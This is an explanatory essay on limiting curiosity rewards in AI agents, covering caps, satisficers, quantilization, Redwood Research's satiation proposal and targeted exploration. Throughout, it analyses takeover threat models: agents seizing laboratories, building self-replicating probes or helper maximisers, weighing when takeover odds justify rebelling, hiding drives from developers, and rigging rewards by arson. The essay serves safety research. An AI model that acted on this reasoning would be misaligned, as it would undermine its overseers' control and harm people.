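A per-step clip does remove the agent's reason to build more computers than it needs for one digit of π per step, because a step that yields a thousand digits earns no more than a step that yields one. The agent still has a reason to keep those computers running forever. A lifetime cap removes that reason but leaves the agent a reason to hurry. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that learns 100 bits in a single step earns a discounted reward of 100, while one that learns them at one bit per step earns only 63. Designers could use both limits together, so that the agent would earn at most 63 and gain nothing by learning faster than one bit per step.

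### Thresholds and appetites

A designer can cap the agent's response to the curiosity reward rather than the reward itself. For example, Cohen and colleagues' BoMAI hands control to a human mentor with probability min{1, η · IG}, where IG is the expected information gain. If η is 0.1 per bit, the probability reaches 1 at ten bits, so an expected gain of 1,000 bits produces the same response as a gain of ten.

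BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, ignores small opportunities to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the procedure. The agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain from the most informative plan available. If that amount is above a threshold ε, the agent follows the plan for a while. Otherwise it takes one step towards ordinary reward and repeats the calculation.

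The threshold ε also affects how long each burst of exploration lasts. The agent explores for what Aslanides and colleagues call an effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a fraction ε of the discounted future is left. With a discount factor of 0.99, this horizon is 230 steps for ε = 0.1 and 459 steps for ε = 0.01. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the agent explore for smaller gains and for longer at a time.

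If the threshold ε stayed fixed, the agent would eventually stop exploring for good. Each burst of exploration has an expected gain above ε, and the agent can't expect to gain more in total than its initial entropy. An agent that starts with four bits of uncertainty and a threshold of 0.1 would therefore expect fewer than 40 bursts. Lattimore instead lets the threshold shrink towards zero, so the agent explores infinitely often. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that this is necessary because otherwise the agent's average performance might never approach the best possible. A designer who wants the agent to stop exploring for good has to give up that guarantee and accept that the agent may overlook something that seemed hardly worth investigating.

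Hunger works differently again, since it stops after a meal and then comes back. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model drives of this kind in animals. They describe the body by variables hᵢ, such as temperature and glucose level, each with an ideal value hᵢ*. The drive is the distance from the ideal,

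D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. With n > m > 1, a large portion of food is more rewarding than a small one, and any portion is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

Recent learning could be such a variable. Suppose its ideal level is 10 bits, it drains away at one bit per hour, and n = 4 and m = 2, which makes the drive equal to the square of the shortfall. An agent that starts from zero and learns quickly earns 100 − 81 = 19 for the first bit and 1 for the tenth. It earns −1 for an eleventh, because overshooting the ideal is a deviation too. (A designer who didn't want to punish surplus learning could count only shortfalls.)

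Keramati and Gutkin prove that in this model, the policy that earns the most reward also minimises the agent's discounted deviations from the ideal if the agent discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the reductions in drive telescope, as the falls in entropy did, so the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. The agent could then go years without learning and lose no reward, provided that it caught up by the end.

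Like the per-step clip, an appetite limits the rate of learning but not the total. The agent in the example needs 24 bits a day to stay satisfied, for as long as it runs. A capable agent that expects to be curious again tomorrow would also have a reason to secure tomorrow's puzzles today, even if it has no appetite for them yet. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment that shows a similar kind of anticipation. Each day for eight days, animals received a distinctive signal followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. They learned to counteract the cooling when the signal came, and on the ninth day, when no injection followed, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents that maximised the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

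### Whether a bounded goal limits effort

Even a goal that an agent can fully achieve might lead it to use unlimited resources. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use some extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, then run another batch of tests, and another. Each batch is worth much less than the one before, but still worth something. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the same point with an agent that wants ten paperclips. It lists the case under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal in a way that harms people.

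Suppose a curious agent earns a reward of 1 for giving the true answer to a question and 0 for a wrong answer. If it is 99% sure of its answer, its expected reward is 0.99. A test that raised its confidence to 99.9% would add 0.009, and another that raised it to 99.99% would add 0.0009. The total gain from further testing stays below 0.01, but there is always some left to gain, so the agent will keep testing if tests are free.

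Bostrom assumes that the extra resources have no relevant cost to the agent and that it has no better alternative. If each test instead costs 0.001, the agent will run the one worth 0.009 and skip the next, which is worth less than it costs. Bostrom also observes that agents may prefer to know less when knowledge is costly. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Discounting the future does not replace a cost, because it shrinks the present cost of a later action by the same factor as the present benefit, as Bostrom notes about acquiring resources.

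A penalty on effort works much better when the reward is capped. If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and each hour of work subtracts 0.001, no plan that takes more than 1,000 hours can be worthwhile. An unlimited reward could justify any number of hours under the same penalty. A capped reward therefore limits effort as long as effort is penalized, and the limit in hours is the cap divided by the hourly penalty.

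The hard part is penalising the agent for everything it causes. If the penalty covers only the agent's own computing time, the agent could avoid it by persuading people to do the work, or by building a machine that builds other machines. Bostrom's example is a self-reproducing space probe. The agent would be penalised once, for building and launching the probe, but the probe's descendants could colonise much of the observable universe.

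The argument is much weaker for a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs rather than on the truth. With a lifetime cap on information gain, the code adds up how far the agent's beliefs have moved, whether or not they are correct, and stops giving reward when the sum reaches C. An agent that had reached its cap and was 99% sure which box held the ball would get no reward for opening the box. It might still be unsure whether it had reached the cap, but it could easily check by learning one more thing and seeing whether it received any reward. It would also have no need to guard the reward it had already received, because that reward cannot be lost.

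This assumes that the agent cares about the reward the code computes, but it might have learned to care about something else, such as being right. Rewarding changes in belief also means rewarding mistaken ones. In the detector example, the agent earned 2.2 bits for coming to believe that the ball was in the wrong box, so a cap of three bits would have left it little to earn for correcting the mistake. The designer has to choose between a reward for true beliefs, which leaves room for endless checking, and a reward that the agent can finish collecting while it is still wrong.

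### Agents that settle for good enough

A capped maximiser is easy to confuse with a *satisficer*, which accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough. Under a cap of 9, an agent still looks for the best plan, the one that maximises the expected value of min(U, 9), where U might be the number of paperclips it makes or the bits it learns. A satisficer with a target of 9 stops looking once it finds a plan for which the expected value of U itself is at least 9. It would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The capped maximiser would value the same gamble at practically nothing and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

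In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) thinks that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would be about as dangerous as a maximiser, although satisficers seem to escape Bostrom's argument. In his example, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it neither makes more nor keeps counting the ones it has. But a maximiser of U, by definition, achieves at least as much expected U as a satisficer in the same position, so the satisficer could also meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser. That may be the easiest way if the alternative is to work out a complicated strategy.

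Readers objected that a satisficer already meeting its target would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it would have no reason not to, since its goal doesn't determine how to choose among plans that are all good enough. A reader called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally, a satisficer whose target is nine paperclips, is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and gets ten if she turns those down. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 on average, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect nine on average, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the show.

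Sally's problem arises because she could only just meet her target by maximising. If the target had been eight, she could have stayed as she was. Armstrong's argument shows that "good enough" is an incomplete instruction, because it leaves open which of the acceptable plans the agent will choose, but it gives no reason to expect that most satisficers would turn themselves into maximisers. The gap is hard to fill. In the same discussion, someone considered requiring the agent never to let its expected utility fall below the target again. Such an agent might stop learning altogether, by blinding itself or turning itself off on reaching the target, since its expectations can't fall if it receives no more information.

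### What a cap leaves open

The main safety benefit of a cap is that it makes gambles less attractive. Suppose an agent's reward is capped at 100 bits, and it can either learn them in a library with a probability of 99% or try to take over a city's laboratories. A takeover that was certain to succeed would only raise its expected reward from 99 to 100. If the chance of failure were above 1%, the agent would do better in the library. An agent without a cap might expect the laboratories to yield a million bits, and would then accept a very high risk of failure.

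This calculation ignores speed. If the laboratories offered all 100 bits at once and the library one bit per step, discounting would make the takeover worth 100 and the library about 63, and the cap would not prevent the takeover. A cap also does not distinguish between ways of learning. If an agent could reach the cap either by reading about human anatomy or by dissecting people, the curiosity reward would give it no reason to prefer reading.

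At the cap, curiosity stops affecting the agent's choices. If the agent has no other goals, all actions have the same value to it, and its next action depends on details the designers may not have considered, such as whether the program picks the first action on its list or a random one. Such an agent has the advantage of having no motive to resist being switched off, but it also has no motive to clean up after itself. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a simple way for a satisficer to reach its target is often to build a maximising helper that gathers resources, and that the helper may keep working after the target is reached. If the agent with the passion for π had built a supercomputer factory to reach its cap sooner, it would gain nothing by shutting the factory down.

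### Random choices and target ranges

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, is one way to decide what an indifferent agent should do. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the plans a human worker might come up with, and ranks the actions by expected utility. The agent then picks at random from the highest-ranked ones, such as the top 10%.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which would score highest by causing a disaster that the utility function overlooks. A maximiser always picks that plan. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% chooses among 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of picking the disastrous one. In general, picking from the top fraction q can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If hundreds of plans would all reach a curiosity cap, a quantilizer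 could choose among them in proportion to how often people would, so it would usually pick a common plan, such as going to the library.

However, its base distribution limits how safe it can be, and the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions is 63%. Real plans by human workers are presumably disastrous much less often than 1 time in 1,000, but a very capable agent would also make far more than 100 decisions.

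The SatisfIA project, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, aims to build agents without any utility function. Its agents pursue *aspirations*, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall within. In SatisfIA's example, a climate-managing AI is asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, instead of the usual approach of maximising some function of the two. The project rejects ordinary satisficing because a satisficer still treats more as better and only stops early, so it may exploit flaws in its objective on the way to the target.

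The proposed decision procedure works roughly as follows.

1. The agent uses its model of the world to work out which results are still possible after each action.
2. It compares these with its aspiration, and works out how the aspiration would have to change if it took the action.
3. It scores the actions on general safety criteria, such as how much they would change the environment, and selects some that look fairly safe.
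4. It picks one of these at random, observes what happens and adjusts its aspiration for good or bad luck.

Suppose an agent aspires to learn between three and five bits today. Reading a book could yield between two and six bits, and an explosion in a laboratory between three and 20. Both actions are compatible with the aspiration, so the agent uses its safety criteria to choose between them, and reads the book. If the first chapter yields two bits, the aspiration for the rest of the day becomes one to three. Since learning 20 bits would be a failure, the agent has no reason to want the explosion. With only a cap, it would be indifferent between five bits and 20 if both exceeded the cap.

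These ideas are at an early stage. When SatisfIA described them in 2024, the project had about a dozen people working a few hours a week, and no firm conclusions. It assumes for now that the agent already has a good model of the world, and it requires designers to write the decision procedure by hand rather than letting it emerge from training. This rules out single neural networks that learn how to decide, and brain-like agents that act on a learned value function. An agent that never maximises anything could also still cause another agent to do so. SatisfIA leaves this problem open and considers a rule against it outside the project's present scope.

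### Satisfying a drive instead of limiting it

Designers might also end up with an AI that has a drive they never intended. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers should consider satisfying such a drive if doing so takes few resources. The paper compares this with feeding people. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but it is compatible with being a good person. Most people would lie or steal if that were their only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people have other ways to get food.

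Redwood's main example is an AI that wants high scores from whatever program grades its work, and doesn't care whether those scores affect the version of the AI that people use. Developers can give it such scores at almost no cost. They first have to find out how much would satisfy it. For a given task they choose a satiation level, say 0.99, and look for a payment S such that the AI is roughly indifferent between

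- receiving S for certain, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and
- a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome if it is unlucky.

From then on, the developers give it S for every task in which they don't catch it undermining their control. An AI that wanted nothing else would have little reason to rebel. If it places no value on the neutral outcome, it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep giving it S. If that probability is 90%, the chance of success would have to be above 89%.

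Curiosity shows how a cap might help, although it isn't one of Redwood's examples. Developers could easily satisfy an AI that wants one good puzzle per task, but they could not give an AI that wants as many digits of π as possible anything close to what it might get by taking over. The lifetime cap has a disadvantage that Redwood's scheme avoids. If Redwood's AI misbehaves, developers can withhold what it wants on the next task, whereas an agent that has already collected its lifetime allowance of curiosity reward has no more of it to lose. Curiosity that returns after being satisfied would give developers more leverage over the agent, but the motive would never quite go away.

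Redwood's most important warning is that satisfying some of an AI's motives gives the remaining ones more influence. Suppose 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is an ambition to gain power. Once the developers satisfy the 90%, the AI behaves essentially like a purely ambitious one, except that it is more averse to getting caught. It might then be safer to leave the 90% unsatisfied. Redwood hopes for the opposite case, in which the AI mostly wants to help and an unintended drive causes most of its bad behaviour. Satisfying that drive would leave the AI free to help.

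Likewise, when an agent's curiosity is capped, its other motives determine what it does once it reaches the cap, and it may still cause harm. Designers who plan to satiate an agent's curiosity therefore need to know what those motives are, and Redwood concedes that this is much harder to establish than whether one particular drive takes little to satisfy.

Satiation may also make an AI lazy. Perhaps the prospect of reward is what keeps it trying after its code has failed the tests for the tenth time. Training may have tuned a mixture of motives that work well together, so removing one could leave the others out of balance. Developers could train the satiated AI to work harder, but this might produce what Redwood calls "hedonic adaptation". Before the extra training, losing the satiating reward might be 50 times as bad for the AI as a takeover would be good. Afterwards, the AI may care so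 much about doing the task well that no reward that developers could easily provide would satisfy it. Redwood is unsure how serious this would be, and its reviewers disagreed. Some expected no loss of usefulness, while others expected the problem to make the proposal unworkable.

The evidence so far is very limited. The post reports two trials of a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, with donations to charity as payment. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind. It reluctantly chose a guaranteed $50 donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. An AI with a hidden drive might give the same answers as one without it, if it expected its developers to disapprove of the drive.

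Redwood doesn't expect satiation to work forever, because a vastly superhuman AI could be confident enough of success to take over anyway. The proposal is mainly for AIs that can't yet do this, and whose desire for high scores makes them cut corners in work that people can't easily check, including safety research.

### How much curiosity learning requires

A designer who wants to be cautious might set the cap very low, but an agent with too little curiosity may never find out what it needs to know. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove how much is enough for one type of agent. They work within active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent weighs what it would learn from an action against how undesirable the results are likely to be. At each step the agent picks the action with the highest

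score = β · (expected information gain) − (expected cost)

where β, the curiosity coefficient, sets how much cost it will accept for a bit of information.

Suppose an agent can take either a cautious measurement, which yields 0.001 bits and carries a penalty of 0.01, or a proper one, which yields 0.5 bits and carries a penalty of 0.1. With β = 0.8, the proper measurement scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the cautious one about −0.01, so the agent chooses the proper one and learns quickly. With β = 0.05, the proper measurement scores only −0.075, while the cautious one still scores about −0.01. The agent then takes the cautious measurement, learns almost nothing, and will probably make the same choice next time.

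Li and colleagues show that an agent of this type will come to believe the truth if three conditions hold.

- The entropy H₀ of its initial beliefs is finite, and the truth is among its hypotheses.
- The false hypotheses, weighted by the agent's belief in them, predict a higher cost than the truth does, by at least some margin A. Without such a difference the costs tell the agent nothing about which hypothesis is right.
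- At every step β is large enough for at least one action to have a score of zero or more. In the example that means β of at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The proof is short and uses the ceiling on total information gain. Since the agent picks the highest score, the action it takes also scores at least zero, so its expected cost is at most β times its expected information gain. Over the agent's lifetime, those gains add up to at most H₀, so the costs add up to at most β · H₀. But by the second condition, every bit of belief the agent still places in false hypotheses raises its expected cost above what the truth would predict. It can't go on holding such beliefs forever without exceeding the total. To bring the average probability of the false hypotheses down to w, it is enough to run for

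T = β · H₀ / (A · w)

steps, where β is the largest value used and A the smallest margin. With four bits of initial uncertainty, β = 2, A = 0.5 and w = 0.1, that makes 160 steps. A larger β lengthens the guarantee, because a more curious agent can afford more wasteful experiments.

The theorem shows that this much curiosity is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. In the example above, the agent already prefers the proper measurement when β is 0.19, although the third condition requires 0.2. The evidence that too little curiosity stops an agent from learning comes from small simulations. In one, the agent had to identify which of six hidden states it was in, and only one of its four actions was informative. Li and colleagues ran it with β at 2, 0.8 and 0.05, averaging over five random seeds, and concluded that learning requires sufficient curiosity. In simulations of a chemical plume,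 an agent had to locate sources or estimate the wind without overloading its sensors. It needed a larger β when the link between its readings and the unknown quantity was weaker, but too large a β made its estimates worse because it explored more than it needed to.

These results are a reason to avoid caps that take effect too early. A lifetime cap in effect sets β to zero when the agent reaches it. This does no harm if the agent already knows what it needs to know, but otherwise it will keep learning only as far as its other goals give it a reason to. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a high β and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident, which ties the limit to the agent's remaining uncertainty rather than to a fixed number of bits. They caution that their guarantees may weaken if the agent's hypotheses are wrong, the world changes or the agent sees only part of it. A general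 agent would probably face all three problems at once.

A cap of four bits on the fall in entropy is exactly enough for finding the ball in one of 16 boxes, provided that the agent uses all four bits on the boxes. If it looks up a digit of π first, it uses 3.3 bits of the cap and has only 0.7 left for the ball. The designer could raise the cap to allow for such distractions, but would have to guess how many there will be, and each increase lets the agent pursue more of them.

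## Rewarding answers to chosen questions only

A capped reward counts every bit of information equally, so an agent can reach the cap by learning facts that nobody needs. Designers can avoid this by choosing a question in advance, such as which of the 16 boxes holds the ball, and rewarding the agent only for what it learns about the answer.

### Information about a single question

Call the designated question Q. The agent gives each possible answer q a probability p(q), which it finds by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses under which q is right. The targeted bonus for an action is the *mutual information* between Q and the observation O that follows:

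I(Q; O) = H(Q) − Σ p(o) · H(Q | o)

H(Q) is the entropy of the agent's belief about the answer before the observation, and H(Q | o) is the entropy after it observes o. The bonus is the expected information gain defined earlier, computed over answers instead of complete hypotheses about the world. If the agent expects to see the same things whatever the answer is, the bonus is zero.

Suppose the question is whether alloy A conducts better than alloy B, and the agent considers yes and no equally likely, so H(Q) is one bit. A laboratory test gives the right answer 90% of the time. After either result the agent is 90% sure, and the remaining entropy is

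−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the test earns 0.53 bits. Repeating it, with independent errors, earns another 0.21 bits on average, because a second result that agrees with the first makes the agent almost certain and one that disagrees puts it back at 50%.

The agent could instead read the serial number on the sample's box, which has 256 equally likely values. It would gain log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information but learn nothing about conductivity, so the targeted bonus would be zero. An untargeted bonus would reward reading the serial number about 15 times as much as running the test.

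The ceiling on total information gain applies here too, with H(Q) in place of H₀. An agent can expect to earn at most one bit from a yes-or-no question, even if its uncertainty about the rest of the world is infinite.

### Learning targets

Most research on targeted exploration aims to save time and data, with little attention to safety. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) describe a "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that tries to learn everything about a complex environment may spend its lifetime on information that doesn't matter. They cite Ronald Howard's 1966 remark that losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

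One proposal is to give the agent a *learning target*, an unknown that contains few bits but lets the agent perform well once it knows the answer. Suppose an agent faces 5,000 levers, each with an unknown average payout between 0 and 1. If the target is the best lever, the agent has log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits, to learn. If the target is the first lever whose payout is within 0.01 of the best, it has only about 8 bits to learn, and if the margin is 0.1, it has about 4.7.

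Lu and colleagues simulated this problem 200 times, giving the agent only 1,000 pulls, too few to try every lever. They measured regret, which is the total reward the agent missed by not always pulling the best lever. As they relaxed the target from the best lever to a good enough one, regret fell steeply, then rose again because a very loose target leads the agent to settle for a poor lever.

The agent in that simulation chose levers by imagining a plausible set of payouts and acting as if it were true. Lu and colleagues recommend *information-directed sampling* as an often better method. It uses the targeted bonus directly, and its simplest form works as follows.

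1. For each action, the agent estimates the shortfall, which is how much reward it expects to lose compared with acting on the target.
2. It also estimates how many bits about the target the action would reveal.
3. It chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise the *information ratio*, the square of the expected shortfall divided by the expected number of bits.
4. It draws an action with those probabilities, observes the result, updates its beliefs and starts again.

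Suppose a thorough test has a shortfall of 1 and reveals 0.5 bits, and a quick test has a shortfall of 0.4 and reveals 0.1 bits. Their ratios of squared shortfall to bits revealed are 1/0.5 = 2 and 0.16/0.1 = 1.6. Running the thorough test one time in six and the quick test otherwise lowers the ratio to 1.5, because the expected shortfall is 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.167 bits. An action with a shortfall of 0.4 that reveals eight irrelevant bits has an infinite ratio, because irrelevant bits don't count as gain, so the agent never takes it.

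The ratio matters because of a theorem that limits regret:

regret ≤ √(bits in the target × sum of the information ratios) + regret of the target itself

By definition, the shortfall at each step is the square root of the product of the ratio and the information gained. The gains add up to at most the number of bits in the target, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the square root in the theorem. If the ratio were 1.5 at each of 1,000 steps, the bound for the 5,000 levers would be 136 with the best lever as the target, 110 + 10 = 120 with a tolerance of 0.01, and 84 + 100 = 184 with a tolerance of 0.1. The simulated regret also fell and then rose as the tolerance increased.

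Designers need to know something about the environment to choose a target well, and Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) call this an onerous burden in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*. They develop agents that choose their own targets by weighing the number of bits against the loss of performance. This may be a sensible way to save data, but it gives up the safety benefit, because designers no longer control what an agent investigates if it chooses questions that help it earn reward.

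### Predictions that matter

Often the designer wants good predictions about a certain kind of case rather than the answer to one question. In *active learning*, a program chooses which examples people should label for it, and the usual score for a candidate (called BALD) is its expected information gain about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, replace this with the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG:

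EPIG(x) = average over x\* of I(y; y\*)

Here y is the unknown label of the candidate x, and y\* is the label of a case x\* drawn at random from those the designer cares about. The program computes the score as follows.

1. It draws a sample of models that fit the data so far.
2. For a candidate x and a target case x\*, it averages the models' predictions to get the probability of each pair of labels.
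3. It compares these with the probabilities the pairs would have if the two labels were unrelated. The distance between the two distributions is the mutual information.
4. It averages over many target cases, asks for the label of the candidate with the highest score, retrains and repeats.

The two scores can diverge widely. Suppose a program measures an unknown curve and has to predict its height between 0 and 1. The correlation between the heights at two points a distance d apart is e^(−d²), so nearby heights are closely related but distant ones are almost unrelated. The program measures the curve at M points, M, 2M and so on up to M². Each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the curve, so ten give about five bits. But with M = 10, the nearest measurement is nine units from the region of interest, and its correlation with any height there is at most e^(−81), which is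 less than 1 in 10³⁵. As M grows, the information about the curve goes to infinity and the relevant information goes to zero.

The effect also appeared in experiments. With 100,000 unlabelled candidates and a budget of 50 labels, the untargeted score produced worse predictions than random selection because it favoured the most extreme candidates. Larger pools contained more of these and made its predictions worse still. EPIG did not have this problem. On three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, it beat or matched the untargeted score. Its lead was largest in a test where the program had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but could request labels for all ten digits. EPIG did almost as well on that test when Bickford Smith and colleagues drew its target cases from the whole pool, without specifying that only 1s and 7s mattered, so part of its advantage comes from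 targeting predictions at all rather than targeting a narrow set of them.

*Causal-EPIG* (2025) applies EPIG to estimating how a treatment's effect varies from case to case. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts EPIG to large pretrained models for tables of data, which take in new examples without retraining. The adapted score is zero exactly when no possible label of the candidate would change the target prediction.

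### Exploring for the best plan

A robot has to get to the right place before it can make a particular observation. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) applies targeting to this situation. The designated question is which sequence of states and actions is best for a given task. The method, Trajectory Information Planning (TIP), has five steps.

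1. The agent draws several possible versions of the world's dynamics from its beliefs.
2. For each version, it works out the best trajectory as if that version were true.
3. It considers a plan for exploring and predicts what it would observe. It then works out how much narrower these predictions would be if it already knew the best trajectory. Since mutual information is symmetric, this equals what the observations would tell it about the best trajectory.
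4. It searches for the plan with the highest score, carries out only the first action, adds the result to its data and plans again.
5. When exploration is over, it drops the bonus and simply pursues reward.

The score covers all the observations in a plan together, since two looks at the same spot reveal less than twice as much as one. A version that added up each observation's separate gain needed more data and did not solve two of the five test problems before its runs ended.

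Mehta and colleagues counted how many observations each method needed before it controlled a simulated system as well as a planner did when given the true dynamics. The three methods below used the same model and planner, so they differ mainly in their exploration objectives. The figures are medians of five runs.

| Problem | Information about the best trajectory | Information about the dynamics | Reward only |
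|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 21 | 36 | 46 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 131 | 161 | 201 |
| Controlling plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 |
| Controlling plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 251 | over 1,000 | 751 |

A widely used method that learns without a model of the world needed between 7,000 and 32,000 observations. But TIP takes a lot of computation, and Mehta and colleagues tested it only on fairly small simulated systems.

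The more relevant result for limiting curiosity is that TIP's model ended up the most accurate of those compared at the points the agent needed for its task. It was not the most accurate at points chosen at random, because the agent had learned less about everything else.

An untargeted explorer is more versatile. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) describes MAX, an agent that trains several models of its environment and plans to visit places where their predictions disagree. In a chain of 50 locations designed to be hard to explore, MAX tried every possible move within about 15 episodes, while two rival methods had covered 40% after 60. MAX needs no task in advance, and the data it gathered with a simulated running robot was used to learn both running and flips. A designer who targets an agent's curiosity gives up some of this versatility, which the agent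 may need if it must later handle unforeseen tasks.

### How a narrow question can lead to broad inquiry

In all these examples, the agent ignores what is irrelevant to its question. But much may be relevant, including facts that reveal nothing about the answer by themselves.

Suppose X and Y are independent unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the designated question is whether they differ (X xor Y). The agent earns nothing for learning the first of them, whichever it is, because the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no. Learning the other one then answers the question and earns one bit of reward.

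An agent that looks only one observation ahead assigns no value to learning either. An agent that plans two steps ahead seeks X even though the bonus for X is zero, because learning X makes the next observation informative. It values learning X at almost one bit (0.99 with a discount factor of 0.99).

The same holds for any number of unknowns. If the question is whether the number of 1s among 100 unknown bits is odd, the agent earns nothing for learning the first 99 bits and one bit of reward for learning the last. The designer rewards only one bit of information, but the agent has to learn 100 to earn it.

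Lu and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the agent has to take the same action many times in a row before it learns anything. Each step before the last forgoes a small reward, and the last step reveals the one bit the agent needs. An agent that chooses at random between two actions would make 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts. Lu and colleagues therefore consider it a virtue for an agent to give up immediate reward for information that comes much later, and they measure information over many steps so that such agents get credit for it. A designer could limit inquiry by making the agent look only one step ahead, but that would also prevent it from answering most hard questions.

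Designers can't easily fix this by excluding whatever looks irrelevant. Bickford Smith and colleagues considered discarding irrelevant examples before the program chooses among them, but rejected this as a general solution because relevance is hard to judge at the start. An example that looks unlike the target cases may still share features with them and be highly informative.

The hardest questions may make almost any resource useful. An agent rewarded for finding out whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy can expect to earn at most one bit for the answer, yet bigger telescopes, faster probes, more money and more factories would all improve its chances. This is the instrumental convergence that Byrnes worries about, and a single unanswered question is enough to cause it. The advantage over an agent curious about π is that the total reward is small and known in advance, so a penalty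 for effort can outweigh it, as with a cap, provided that the penalty covers everything the agent sets in motion. The agent should also lose interest once it has the answer, although it can be difficult to decide when a question is settled.

### Making the future predictable

Targeting can also fail because the agent can change the answer. Suppose the designated question is whether a factory will be open on Friday, and the agent considers yes and no equally likely. It could inspect the factory's order book, which indicates the right answer 90% of the time and so earns 0.53 bits. It could wait until Friday and earn the full bit then. Or it could burn the factory down tonight and be certain that it will be closed on Friday. If the bonus is the fall in entropy since before the agent chose an action, burning the factory down earns the full bit immediately.

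A designer might try to prevent this by having the code first work out how uncertain the answer would be given the agent's chosen action, and then reward only the uncertainty that observations remove. Arson would then earn nothing, because the answer is already certain once the agent has chosen to burn the factory down. But the agent would gain by making the answer depend on something it will soon observe. If it can either close the factory or keep it open, it can toss a coin and act on the result. Given that plan, the answer is uncertain by one bit before the toss and certain after it, so the agent earns one bit within seconds.

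This second rule can reward an agent for creating uncertainty. If the factory is 95% likely to be open, an agent that doesn't interfere can learn only 0.29 bits on average about whether it is open, but an agent that makes the opening depend on a coin toss still earns a full bit.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse a closely related problem, in which agents have to learn what their reward function is while already acting to maximise it. In their running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and is worth 10 to a child who adopts it, while the doctor's is worth 1. The child's power over the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

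- Suppose the child knows that its mother would say banker and its father doctor. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change which reward function it can expect to end up with.
- Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. Whomever the child asks, the chance of "banker" is 50%, so the process is *unriggable*. The child still has an influence, because in cases where the parents would disagree, the outcome depends on whom it asks.
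- Suppose the parents always agree, although the child doesn't know on what. Then asking either of them only reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. The process is *uninfluenceable*.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but a chess example shows why unriggability alone isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. The probability that the goal is a white victory is 50% whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

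Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss curiosity. The child prefers one particular answer, whereas a curious agent only wants to find out what the answer is. But their distinctions carry over fairly directly. Burning down the factory corresponds to rigging, since it lowers the probability that the factory will be open from 50% to zero. Tying the factory to a fair coin leaves the probability at 50%, so a rule against rigging would not exclude it. To exclude both, the designer needs a question whose answer the agent cannot influence at all.

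### Questions the agent cannot influence

Many scientific questions meet this condition. The agent can't change which of two alloys conducts better, what the thousandth digit of π is or whether the factory was open last Friday. Destroying or forging last Friday's records wouldn't help it either, since it learns nothing from reading a record it knows it forged. Most of the learning targets in the experiments also met this condition. The levers' average payouts were fixed, and the best trajectory for a pendulum depends on its physics.

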